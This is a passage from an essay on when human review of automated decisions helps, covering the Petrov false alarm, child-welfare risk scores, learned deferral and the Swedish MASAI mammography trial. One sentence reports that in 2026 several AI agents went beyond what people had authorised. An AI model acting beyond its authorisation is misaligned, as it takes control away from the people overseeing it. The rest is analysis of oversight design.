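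Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person can refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing next to their desk. One of their solutions is to have someone else independently check some of the approvals.

Engineers who find the safe tools slow may also start using emergency access every day, with fewer checks and a less useful record. A log may show that someone opened an emergency session but not clearly show what they did. At Google, a team may review the previous week's emergency access at a regular meeting. If people keep needing it for the same task, Barrett and colleagues think the team should build a safer tool for that task.

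### Conditions for restricting access

An organisation has the strongest case for taking a decision away from people when it can define the hazard precisely. The F-16 system has to detect when the plane is about to hit the ground, which is much easier to specify than "a bad treatment plan". Engineers also need to test the automatic response, including with broken sensors and in unusual conditions. MCAS did what its designers intended, but it was acting on a false sensor reading.

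The case for limiting human access is stronger when there is little time to act. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to choose between two instructions, and an unconscious F-16 pilot can't choose. But a lack of time isn't enough by itself, because an automatic response to a false alarm could be disastrous. In 1983, a false warning of American missiles might have led to disaster if the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had not doubted it.

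If people have time to think, restricting how they act may be better than taking the decision away from them. Google's engineers can still decide to stop a program, but they have to send the command through a proxy. The operators at Three Mile Island had time but misunderstood what was happening, so the regulator's new rule required specific readings before anyone turned the cooling down.

People also need a stop control that works during the failures it is meant for. Google's advice to have a "Big Red Button" is sensible, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew had switches that cut off MCAS and still couldn't bring the nose up. Tests therefore have to check both that the button works and that people can regain control after pressing it.

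DocBot's treatment plans don't meet these conditions. The hospital can't precisely define every kind of bad plan, and a doctor usually has time to read one. A drug pump that refuses any dose above a fixed limit would be easier to justify, because the hospital can define and test the limit, and a nurse who types an extra zero could kill a patient before anyone notices. Some patients may need more than the limit allows, so the hospital would still need a quick way for two doctors to lift it, and a record of how often they do.

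## When is human involvement worth having?

People often want humans involved in automated decisions because a person may know a fact that the machine lacks, notice that conditions have changed, or see that the machine's data are wrong. For example, a doctor who lifts the limit on a drug pump may know something about the patient that the limit doesn't reflect. Other reasons for involving people, such as dignity and the right to contest a decision, would apply even if doctors made more mistakes than DocBot.

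### The broken-leg problem

Meehl's broken-leg case is the standard example of a fact that should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore that prediction. Statisticians can't easily add broken legs to the formula, because hardly any of their past cases include one, and many other rare events could also keep someone at home.

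In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport made a more general objection to statistical prediction. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. He had a point, since other facts about that delinquent may justify a different figure, but a judge who rejects the 80% still has to find a better estimate.

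A reviewer can find it hard to tell a real broken leg from a fact that only feels as decisive. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. In 20 of the 100 errors, the reviewer can see a decisive fact that the formula lacks. If she changes only those 20, accuracy rises to 92%. But if she also changes 60 ordinary predictions because someone sounded tired or unusually keen, she does more harm than good. At its usual accuracy, the formula would have been right about 55 of these, so she fixes 5 and spoils 55. Accuracy falls to 87%, below the formula's original 90%, even with the 20 justified corrections.

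A broken leg is easy to verify, and it clearly disrupts plans for an evening out. A patient's allergy is similar. But a manager's impression that an applicant is motivated is neither easy to verify nor obviously decisive.

In *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, Luchins (2012) defends clinicians against the research that favours formulas. He objects that the studies took place in the laboratory rather than a clinical context and examined single decisions, and he thinks this helps explain why attempts to bring statistical techniques into clinical practice have generally failed. The objection has some force, because Meehl's comparison starts after someone has gathered the facts, whereas a doctor also decides what to ask and which test to order, and may discover the broken leg by doing so. But the objection doesn't justify relying on professional judgement in general, since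 the bail judges and hiring managers were doing their real jobs when they did worse than the statistical advice.

A formula can also go out of date. If an antibiotic normally fails in 10% of patients, a formula based on past cases may keep recommending it after a resistant infection arrives. A doctor may notice the change before anyone updates the formula. Three failures in a row would happen by chance only one time in a thousand, so a doctor who sees them has good reason to intervene. But two or more failures among ten patients would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so a doctor who reacts to those may be mistaking bad luck for a real change.

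### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best field evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, whose child-welfare tool Green criticised. Call workers there decide whether to send someone to investigate ("screen in") a report of possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as the family's previous contact with welfare services. If the score for the risk of the authorities removing a child from home reaches 18, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

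The county later discovered that a technical fault had put wrong data into some of the scores. Database queries had returned zeros in place of the real figures, so the calculation could leave out parts of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. It would have been unethical to create these errors deliberately for an experiment.

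The researchers studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 so they could compare decisions before and after the tool arrived. They left out reports that workers had to investigate by law and those linked to an already open investigation.

The workers did use the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after they got it, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases that deserved the mandatory label. They also went against the tool more often when it was wrong. They screened in 66% of all cases labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake.

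The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations that followed support their choices. In this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited.

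These results are encouraging, but the workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels, so a mistake made an override only somewhat more likely. The recalculated score is also a prediction, so a worker who disagreed with it may have been right. The study shows that people partly made up for a faulty tool, but not whether they would have done better than a working one.

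De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers could correct for the fault because they had other sources of information. They had heard the call and could look up the correct figures for the family in the county's database. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and those who started later might not do as well.

The tool showed workers a score but not the figures behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the figures might have exposed the fault. But it might also have led workers to trust the wrong figures and stop checking the originals.

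### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and soon reported four more. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his commander that the reports were false. He was right; the system had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as a missile launch.

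Petrov had good reasons to doubt the warning. According to Physics Today, the main one was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage of missiles, not five. Ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, showed nothing, although it could detect missiles only some time after launch. He also knew the satellite system unusually well. *In the Thick of It*, an article from Russia Matters, describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning it, and adds that the Soviet Union had put it into service before it was fully ready. Even so, he was far from certain. In an interview that the Los Angeles Times published as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he remembered being "only 50/50".

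Experts disagree about how much depended on him. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the same interviewers that the Soviet leadership would have waited for radar to confirm the attack. Pavel Podvig, who runs the research project Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), argues that it would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Chatham House, a British research institute, takes the danger more seriously, arguing that passing on the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, which would have made the chain of command ready for a launch order. Both sides could be right, since a preliminary command would have removed a barrier to launching without launching anything.

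Even if Petrov did prevent a nuclear war, one success is very weak evidence of how often a human would succeed. After one success in one attempt, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. That calculation also assumes the case was chosen at random, but Petrov is famous because he was right. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have done just as well that night, but would have been useless in a real attack. To estimate how well officers judge alarms, researchers would need to know about the alarms that officers wrongly relayed and the ones they dismissed without anyone hearing of it. Researchers could not measure how often officers dismiss real attacks, because there have been none.

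The Arms Control Association describes an American false alarm that went differently. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard that computers were reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was a minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation, and he stopped because he learned that software for simulating an attack had fed into the live warning system, not because he doubted the computers.

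An automatic rule that waited for radar to confirm the satellites' warning would also have prevented a Soviet launch in 1983. But somebody would have had to think of that rule in advance, whereas Petrov could reason about a fault he hadn't expected. This is a strong reason to have a person in such a role, especially one who knows the system as well as he did.

### Dignity and the person affected

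People can object to a machine's decision on grounds of dignity even if the decision is right. They can argue that someone who faces prison or the loss of her children deserves to have her situation considered by a person who understands what the decision would mean for her.

A signature on every decision doesn't meet this demand. If a judge signs 200 automated decisions in a morning, nobody has considered any of the 200 people. It would be better to have someone who listens to the person, explains the decision and takes their reply seriously. A hospital could ask a doctor to discuss DocBot's plan with the patient and report any new facts, without letting the doctor change the plan on a hunch. This would take more time but wouldn't reduce accuracy.

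Some people would say that listening isn't enough and that a human must make the decision. Requiring this may make decisions less accurate. The loss of accuracy is easier to justify when the person affected accepts the risk for herself. A patient can choose a less accurate doctor, but a defendant who prefers a human judge can't accept the risk on behalf of a future victim.

Most research on human oversight concerns the judge, doctor or recruiter who uses the machine. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for decisions that transform a person's life and can't be undone. Someone who opts knows she is giving up other lives she might have led. People can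 also drift into a new life through many small steps without noticing that they have committed themselves.

An "illusion of opting" arises when an AI system seems to offer someone a meaningful choice while weakening her ability to make one. Suppose a university's software ranks courses by a student's chance of graduating. A staff member checks each ranking for errors, and the student freely picks a course near the top. She may never think about the course ranked thirtieth, or ask whether her chance of graduating is what matters most to her. The staff member's check protects her from errors in the ranking but gives her no say in what the software measures.

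Ji wants institutions to admit what people can't learn about their future from a prediction, to allow for differences in their circumstances, and to repair the damage when a recommended path goes wrong. For the student, this could mean a real chance to change course later. Ji doesn't measure how often the illusion occurs. Ji accepts that parents and teachers also influence what young people see as possible, but thinks AI can turn many loose influences into a single path before a person has had time to test it. Whether AI does this more than a forceful parent is an open question. But even if AI is no worse, the staff member's check would still do little for the student.

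### Accountability

When a decision does harm, the people it hurt may want someone to explain it, apologise and face consequences. People can also be more careful when they know they may have to answer for a mistake. These are good reasons to make a person responsible, but only if it is fair to hold that person responsible.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone with causal power, enough knowledge and self-control is morally responsible. On their view, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. If so, a hospital can't create accountability by appointing someone who can't prevent the harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

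*Don't blame me* recommends giving overseers a good understanding of the situation and a real choice if they are meant to prevent unethical outcomes. It suggests that both may matter less if the only aim is better performance. That seems doubtful, because overseers who understand little and can change little are unlikely to improve performance much either.

The person closest to a decision may not be the right one to hold responsible. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers and give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist can correct the report on one patient. Other staff can track the tool's results over time and have it retrained if the results get worse, and a compliance officer can order retraining after patients complain.

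If the radiologist overlooks obvious bleeding because the tool reported none, she should answer for it. If the tool has been getting worse for months, the people who were supposed to monitor it are more responsible, or the managers who gave nobody time to do so. To hold the right people accountable, the hospital needs a record of who could have changed what, and when. The radiologist's signature provides only a small part of that record, and it can leave her taking the blame for other people's decisions.

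### The right to contest a decision

Someone who contests a decision may know that the institution has her income wrong or has mistaken her for somebody else. She needs to reach a person who will hear her case and who, as In-Mind points out, has the authority to change the result.

Human involvement can be worth having even if a person doesn't approve every case. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a month and has 500 hours for human review. It could give three minutes to each decision, or 50 minutes to each of 600 appeals. Three minutes may be just long enough to read a form, but in 50 minutes a reviewer can hear the applicant's explanation and check it, and may learn facts that the software and a quick reader would both have missed.

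However, some of the people who most need an appeal won't make one. Ji notes that disadvantaged people often have fewer trusted people to guide them and less experience dealing with institutions. Applicants who receive too much money also have little reason to complain. The office should therefore set aside some of its hours to check a random sample of decisions, and tell every applicant in plain language how to reach a reviewer.

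The appeal also has to come in time. An appeal can correct a wrongly denied benefit after the fact, because the office can pay the money late, but it can't undo an amputation. If a decision is irreversible, the person affected needs a chance to contest it before it is carried out, which may justify involving a human in every such case.

### Democratic control

Mckernon and Shovelain make a political argument for human involvement in their essay *Keep humans in the loop*. They use "loop" to mean a whole social system, such as an economy or an army, not just one decision. They worry about coordination failures, in which everyone follows their own incentives and the result is bad for all. For example, countries may keep cutting taxes to attract businesses until they all have lower taxes than they want.

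Mckernon and Shovelain argue that people who hold some power in a system limit such failures. Workers can object to orders that would harm others, customers can refuse to buy, and voters can remove a government. Most people also have some empathy for those they deal with. If machines replace the people in a system, it may move further from what is good for humans. For example, an army of autonomous weapons would depend less on soldiers' willingness to fight, and the public might pay less attention to a war in which few of its own soldiers died.

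They would automate roles with few human connections before roles that connect many people. Replacing someone who enters data alone removes little human contact, but replacing someone who connects many others can leave those people with no human link. In network terms, the first role is a "leaf", a point with few connections, and the second is a "cut vertex", a point whose removal splits the network in two. If an organisation does automate a connecting role, they want the people on either side to be able to reach each other, as a customer in a restaurant with digital ordering can still ask for the manager.

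The essay relies on examples and doesn't test whether systems with more human power serve people better. Its tax example also comes from a system with many people in it. Mckernon and Shovelain claim only that people reduce coordination failures, so the example doesn't refute them, but it shows that people can provide limited protection against such failures. People also have less empathy for outsiders, as the essay accepts, and may use their power against them. An official's power to refuse orders can protect the public from a cruel one, but officials can also use it to deny a minority benefits required by a law that voters' representatives passed.

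The argument better supports letting people decide what a system is for, see its results and shut it down. If a parliament sets the tax rates and software calculates each bill, having a clerk approve the sums wouldn't give voters any more power. But voters would lose power if the software's owner could change the rates without their consent, or if the state depended so heavily on the software that nobody could turn it off. Workers who can refuse or report an unlawful order are another safeguard, which a state would lose if machines carried out all its orders.

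In 2026, several AI agents went beyond what people had authorised. These incidents support keeping the authority to stop a system, but they don't show that approving every step provides that authority, since approval fatigue can set in long before anything goes wrong.

### When more involvement means more control

A person's job determines what they need in order to add control. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the machine fails, so she must know enough about the current situation to do so safely. In error detection, she must be able to recognise the machine's errors and have a way to correct them. For synergy, she must also leave the machine's correct outputs alone. A pilot may be an excellent backup for an autopilot but unable to improve on it during a normal flight.

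Adding more people helps less if they have the same abilities and information. Suppose DocBot makes yes-or-no decisions with 80% accuracy, and each reviewer corrects 40% of the errors she sees and spoils 5% of the right decisions. The first reviewer raises accuracy to 84%. A second reviewer, who checks the first's results and makes mistakes independently of her, raises it to 86.2%. No number of such reviewers could raise it above 89%, because at that point each new reviewer would spoil as many decisions as she fixed. If the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, they will achieve even less.

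It also matters whose goal the control serves. A benefits office that wants to cut spending may get more control by hiring staff to reject claims, but this doesn't give applicants more control. They gain some if the office hires someone who can hear their appeals and reverse its decisions.

Adding a person increases control if she has relevant information, can use it in time to change the result, and prevents more harm than she causes. A pharmacist who can see records that DocBot lacks, and can stop a prescription, would probably meet these conditions. A third doctor who spends two minutes on the same summary as the first two probably wouldn't meet them.

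## How can work be divided by who does it better?

A doctor may be better than DocBot with some patients and worse with others. If she reviews every plan, she also changes plans for patients DocBot handles better. The hospital could instead give each patient to whichever is more likely to get the diagnosis right. This is called skill-matched allocation, and it can leave most of DocBot's work without a human check.

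### Fitts's list and its critics

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues made a famous early attempt to divide work by ability. They listed what people did better and what the machines of the time did better. Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation*, a blog post for engineers who run websites, reproduces the list. People were better at noticing faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, generalising from examples, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once.

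Some of this list is out of date, since computers now store far more than anyone can remember, and software can recognise signs of cancer on X-rays. But even a current list would be too general for a hospital to use in dividing its work. The hospital couldn't use "people are better at judgement" to decide which of tomorrow's patients should see a doctor.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised a more basic objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). They argued that giving one step to a machine also changes the work that people still do, and creates new tasks and new ways to fail. If DocBot writes the treatment plans, for example, a doctor no longer thinks a case through by writing one. She also has to enter the patient's details in the format DocBot needs, and learn when to distrust the result.

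Kitchen Soap quotes a related argument by Woods and Erik Hollnagel that dividing work by ability assumes designers can describe each situation in advance, and that people and machines each perform almost equally well every time. It also assumes that one task can change hands without affecting the others.

Hollnagel and Woods, like Bainbridge, criticise the "left-over principle", under which engineers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest without checking whether people are good at it. Some of the remaining tasks are too rare or too cheap to be worth automating, and others are too complex for the designers to analyse.

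These objections don't rule out dividing the work, but a hospital can't assume that its doctors will be as accurate after the division as they were when they saw every patient.

### Deciding case by case

Fitts compared people and machines by kind of work, but a hospital can also compare them case by case. Let *m* be the chance that the machine gets a case right, and *h* the chance that a person does. If all errors are equally bad and people's time is free, the person should handle the case whenever *h* is greater than *m*.

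People's time usually isn't free. If an error costs *L*, and a human decision costs *k* more than a machine's, the person should get the case only if

(*h* − *m*) × *L* > *k*

For example, if an error costs $200 and the person's time costs $10, the person has to be more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the machine.

When some errors are worse than others, the less accurate party may be the better choice. Suppose that in 100 scans of a certain kind, the machine misses 4 cancers and raises 6 false alarms, while a doctor misses 1 cancer and raises 12 false alarms. The doctor makes more errors, 13 to the machine's 10. But if a missed cancer is five times as bad as a false alarm, the machine's errors do as much harm as 26 false alarms and the doctor's do as much as 17, so the doctor should read these scans.

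To see how much dividing the work can help, suppose a newer version of DocBot has to diagnose 1,000 patients. The hospital can tell in advance which 800 cases are easy and which 200 are hard, and all errors are equally bad.

| | 800 easy cases | 200 hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocBot's accuracy | 97% | 70% | 91.6% |
| Doctors' accuracy | 88% | 82% | 86.8% |

DocBot is better overall, but doctors are better at the hard cases. If DocBot diagnoses the 800 easy cases and doctors diagnose only the 200 hard ones, DocBot gets 776 right and the doctors get 164 right, for a total of 940 out of 1,000, or 94.0%. That is 24 fewer errors than if DocBot diagnosed everyone, or about one fewer for every eight patients the doctors see.

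Suppose a doctor reviews all 1,000 diagnoses instead, with a catch rate of 40% and a harmful override rate of 5%. She fixes about 34 of DocBot's 84 errors but spoils about 46 of its 916 correct diagnoses. Accuracy falls from DocBot's 91.6% to 90.4%, even though the hospital uses five times as much human review as the split required.

The harm comes from the easy cases, where she fixes about 10 errors and spoils about 39 correct diagnoses. On the hard cases, she fixes 24 and spoils 7. If she reviewed only the hard cases, overall accuracy would be 93.3%, nearly as high as if doctors diagnosed those cases themselves. A real reviewer's rates might differ between easy and hard cases, so the hospital would have to measure them separately.

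The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If the hospital missorts one in ten easy cases and one in ten hard ones, doctors get 80 easy cases that DocBot would have handled better, and DocBot keeps 20 hard ones. Accuracy falls by about one point to 93.0%, which is still better than either DocBot or the doctors alone.

### When the machine is unsure

A simpler rule is to give people the cases the machine is unsure about. This would work in the example, as long as DocBot is unsure about the hard cases, because doctors get 82% of them right. If doctors got only 65% right, handing over the hard cases would reduce correct diagnoses among them from 140 to 130, and overall accuracy would drop to 90.6%. DocBot may also be unsure because an X-ray is too blurred for anyone to read, in which case taking another X-ray would help more than having a doctor read the blurred one.

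The rule can also leave the machine with cases that a person should get. DocBot may give a prescription 95% confidence only because it has no record of the patient's allergy. A pharmacist with the allergy record would do better, but the rule would never send her the case. A good rule therefore needs to estimate both the person's and the machine's performance on a case.

### Learning to defer

Computer scientists use the term "learning to defer" for training a system on past cases to decide when to hand a case to a person. For each past case, they need the machine's answer, the answer a person gave without seeing the machine's, and the correct answer.

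The simplest method is to sort past cases by the machine's confidence and compare how well people and the machine did within each group. The figures in this example are invented.

| DocBot's confidence | DocBot's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 98% | 89% | DocBot |
| 80% to 95% | 88% | 85% | DocBot |
| 60% to 80% | 71% | 83% | Doctor |
| Below 60% | 52% | 48% | DocBot, unless a further test is possible |

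Doctors get only the third group. They don't get the cases where DocBot's confidence is lowest, because they do even worse on those. The rule could also use other facts, such as the patient's age or whether the doctor has records that DocBot lacks. But each further division leaves fewer past cases per group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Other methods train the machine together with the rule for handing cases over. They try to minimise the machine's errors on the cases it keeps plus the person's errors on the cases it hands over. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, 2020) does this by giving the machine "defer" as an extra answer. If the machine is choosing between five diseases, deferring is a sixth option. Training makes the machine more likely to choose the right disease, and also more likely to defer on cases that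 the human expert got right. The machine can then specialise, doing badly on cases that the experts handle well and improving on the others.

Both methods need human answers for every kind of case. If doctors have only treated the hard cases, their records can't show how well they would do on the easy ones.

### Dividing statements between people and an AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated August 2026) tested this kind of division in the fact-checking experiment that Moehring discussed in the interview with Krass.

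In a 2024 online experiment, researchers asked American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and got 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without internet access. It gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities to match how often statements were true, so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

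In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. When this was 50%, the AI was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by agreeing with the AI. The best division was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and give people the ones in between.

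In the second stage, 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The table also shows how accurate the AI was on its own.

| Arrangement | Statements that people judged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | All | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's probability | All | 72.3% |
| People with a rough, three-level version of it | All | 72.5% |
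| AI alone | None | 73.3% |
| Divided, people don't see the AI's probability | Only those the AI was unsure about | 74.7% |
| Divided, people see the AI's probability | Only those the AI was unsure about | 74.9% |

Under the two divided arrangements, nobody read the statements that the AI decided. The researchers calculated the AI's accuracy on these from its adjusted probabilities.

The best division was 2.6 points more accurate than having people judge every statement with the AI's help, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. These gains in accuracy are modest, but the division also saved people more than half their time. They averaged 20 seconds per statement, counting those they never saw as zero, compared with 45 seconds when they judged every statement with the AI's help.

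Showing people the AI's probability for the statements it was unsure about added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Nearly all of the benefit came from choosing who judged each statement, rather than from having a person and the AI work on the same one. The researchers also calculated that the best formula for combining people's opinions with the AI's probabilities would have been 75.3% accurate, hardly better than simply dividing the statements between them.

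The overconfidence Moehring described was substantial. In the first stage, 29% of the statements participants called definitely false were true. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, though this seems to have reduced their accuracy only slightly.

How much dividing the work helps depends on how good the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. Sol alone got 86.4% of the statements right. Under the best division, people would still judge 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% when the AI was GPT-4o, but this would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people judged every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

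These estimates assume that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The researchers didn't test this assumption. Sol's accuracy may also be higher than 86.4%, because when the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, they found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The participants were amateurs, though, and professional fact-checkers might do better than Sol on more of the statements.

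### CoDoC

Medical researchers had already tried learned deferral on old patient records. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) described CoDoC, a system from a team led by Google researchers. CoDoC learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the correct diagnosis, without using the medical image. For each new case, it either uses the AI's answer or sends the case to the usual human readers.

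The team tested CoDoC on records from a British breast-screening programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with a further opinion if they disagreed. CoDoC would have reduced false positives by 25% and the clinicians' workload by 66%, without missing more cancers. No radiologist would have read the cases in which CoDoC accepted the AI's answer, and the rest would have gone through the normal human process.

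This was a simulation using mammograms that people had already read, so it couldn't show how radiologists' behavior might change if CoDoC were used to select which mammograms they read. Dekker and Woods warned about this kind of change.

### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial tested a more cautious division on real patients. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, which is about one more cancer for every 2,300 second readings.

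Second readings would be more productive if radiologists concentrated them on the women most likely to have cancer. Earlier studies of Transpara, the AI system in the trial, suggested it could identify these women. In those studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening were among the roughly 10% of mammograms that Transpara rated riskiest.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to normal double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI group, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a mammogram alone.

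The trial therefore removed the second reading for about 92% of the women in the AI group, but kept at least one human reading for everyone. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests, and in difficult cases two of them met to decide. Radiologists could see Transpara's risk score as they read. For scores of 8 or more, they could also turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas, after first reading the mammogram without them.

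The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last two come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
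|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. But Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had no more cases of the least aggressive type of non-invasive cancer than the other group.

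Interval cancers are a better test of what screening misses. Doctors diagnose these after a screening that didn't find cancer, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The AI group had 12% fewer, but this could be due to chance, since the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result met the trial's preset standard, which was that AI-supported screening should not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

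MASAI is strong evidence that this programme could remove nearly half of its human readings without getting worse results. It is weaker evidence for matching work to skill, because radiologists in the AI group not only did fewer second readings but also saw Transpara's scores and marks. Removing readings is unlikely to have revealed more cancers, so the scores and marks probably helped radiologists with the readings that remained. The trial also didn't measure whether Transpara or a radiologist would do better alone on each kind of mammogram.

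It also doesn't show that radiologists are unnecessary. Transpara marked 655 mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9%. Following Transpara every time would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they did call back. Some of those 400 may have had cancer, but most probably didn't.

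ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, tested larger reductions in human reading. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI detected 4% more cancers than the usual two radiologists, while AI alone detected 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. But Hernström and colleagues explain that two radiologists discussed any mammogram the AI flagged, so even "AI alone" replaced only the first readings, and people still decided whether to call a woman back.

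MASAI used one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced, so other programmes may get different results. The AI group's detection rate was about 20% higher after the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the final results. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the earlier difference was not statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the rate may have risen because the radiologists got used to the AI and came to trust it more.

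### Where a division can fail

Dividing the work, like reviewing it, can't help with cases that both the person and the machine get wrong. In the example with 200 hard cases, doctors get 36 wrong. If DocBot gets some of those 36 right, a better rule could leave those cases to DocBot. If it gets the same 36 wrong, no rule can raise accuracy on the hard cases above 82%.

People and machines seem to share some difficulties. The fact-checkers were somewhat more accurate on statements the AI was sure about, even when they couldn't see its probability, so statements that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for them too. In MASAI, screening in the AI group found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular ones (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. This may hint at a blind spot, but the difference could easily be chance.

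A division that works today can also become outdated. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and DocBot's accuracy on easy cases falls from 97% to 85% while its confidence scores stay the same. Doctors, at 88%, would now do better, but they no longer see these cases and may not notice the change. The hospital could give doctors a random sample of easy cases, but it would also have to find out who was right, because doctors get 12% of easy cases wrong and would often disagree with DocBot even if nothing had changed.

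A rule based on the machine's confidence also depends on how well that confidence reflects its accuracy. If DocBot is just as confident about the hard cases as the easy ones, the rule can't separate them, so DocBot keeps all 1,000 and accuracy is 91.6% again.

Even the way researchers measure an AI's confidence can greatly affect accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues normally calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as the next word, and its accuracy was 73.3%. When they asked it to state a probability instead, its accuracy was only 67.5%, barely better than calling every statement true. The estimated accuracy of the best division of work between GPT-4o and people fell from 75.7% to 70.7%.

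The people in a divided system may also get worse at their part of the work. A doctor who sees only hard cases may get tired, or lose her sense of what an ordinary patient looks like. If the doctors' accuracy on hard cases fell from 82% to 70%, they would do no better than DocBot. Neither trial can rule this out, because the fact-checkers worked only briefly and the radiologists in MASAI still read thousands of ordinary mammograms.

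The hospital could give doctors some easy cases to keep them in practice. Doctors get 88% of these cases right and DocBot gets 97%, so using the doctors' answers would add about nine errors per 100 cases. The hospital could avoid this by treating the cases as practice and using DocBot's diagnosis for the patient, unless the doctor finds specific information that wasn't available to DocBot.

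## How can people and organisations correct for the bias?

An organisation can correct for the bias by testing whether a human step prevents the harm it is supposed to prevent. Take the benefits office with 10,000 automated decisions a month and 500 hours for human review. After complaints about wrongful refusals, its manager wants a clerk to spend three minutes approving each decision before it goes out. (The office and its figures are invented.)

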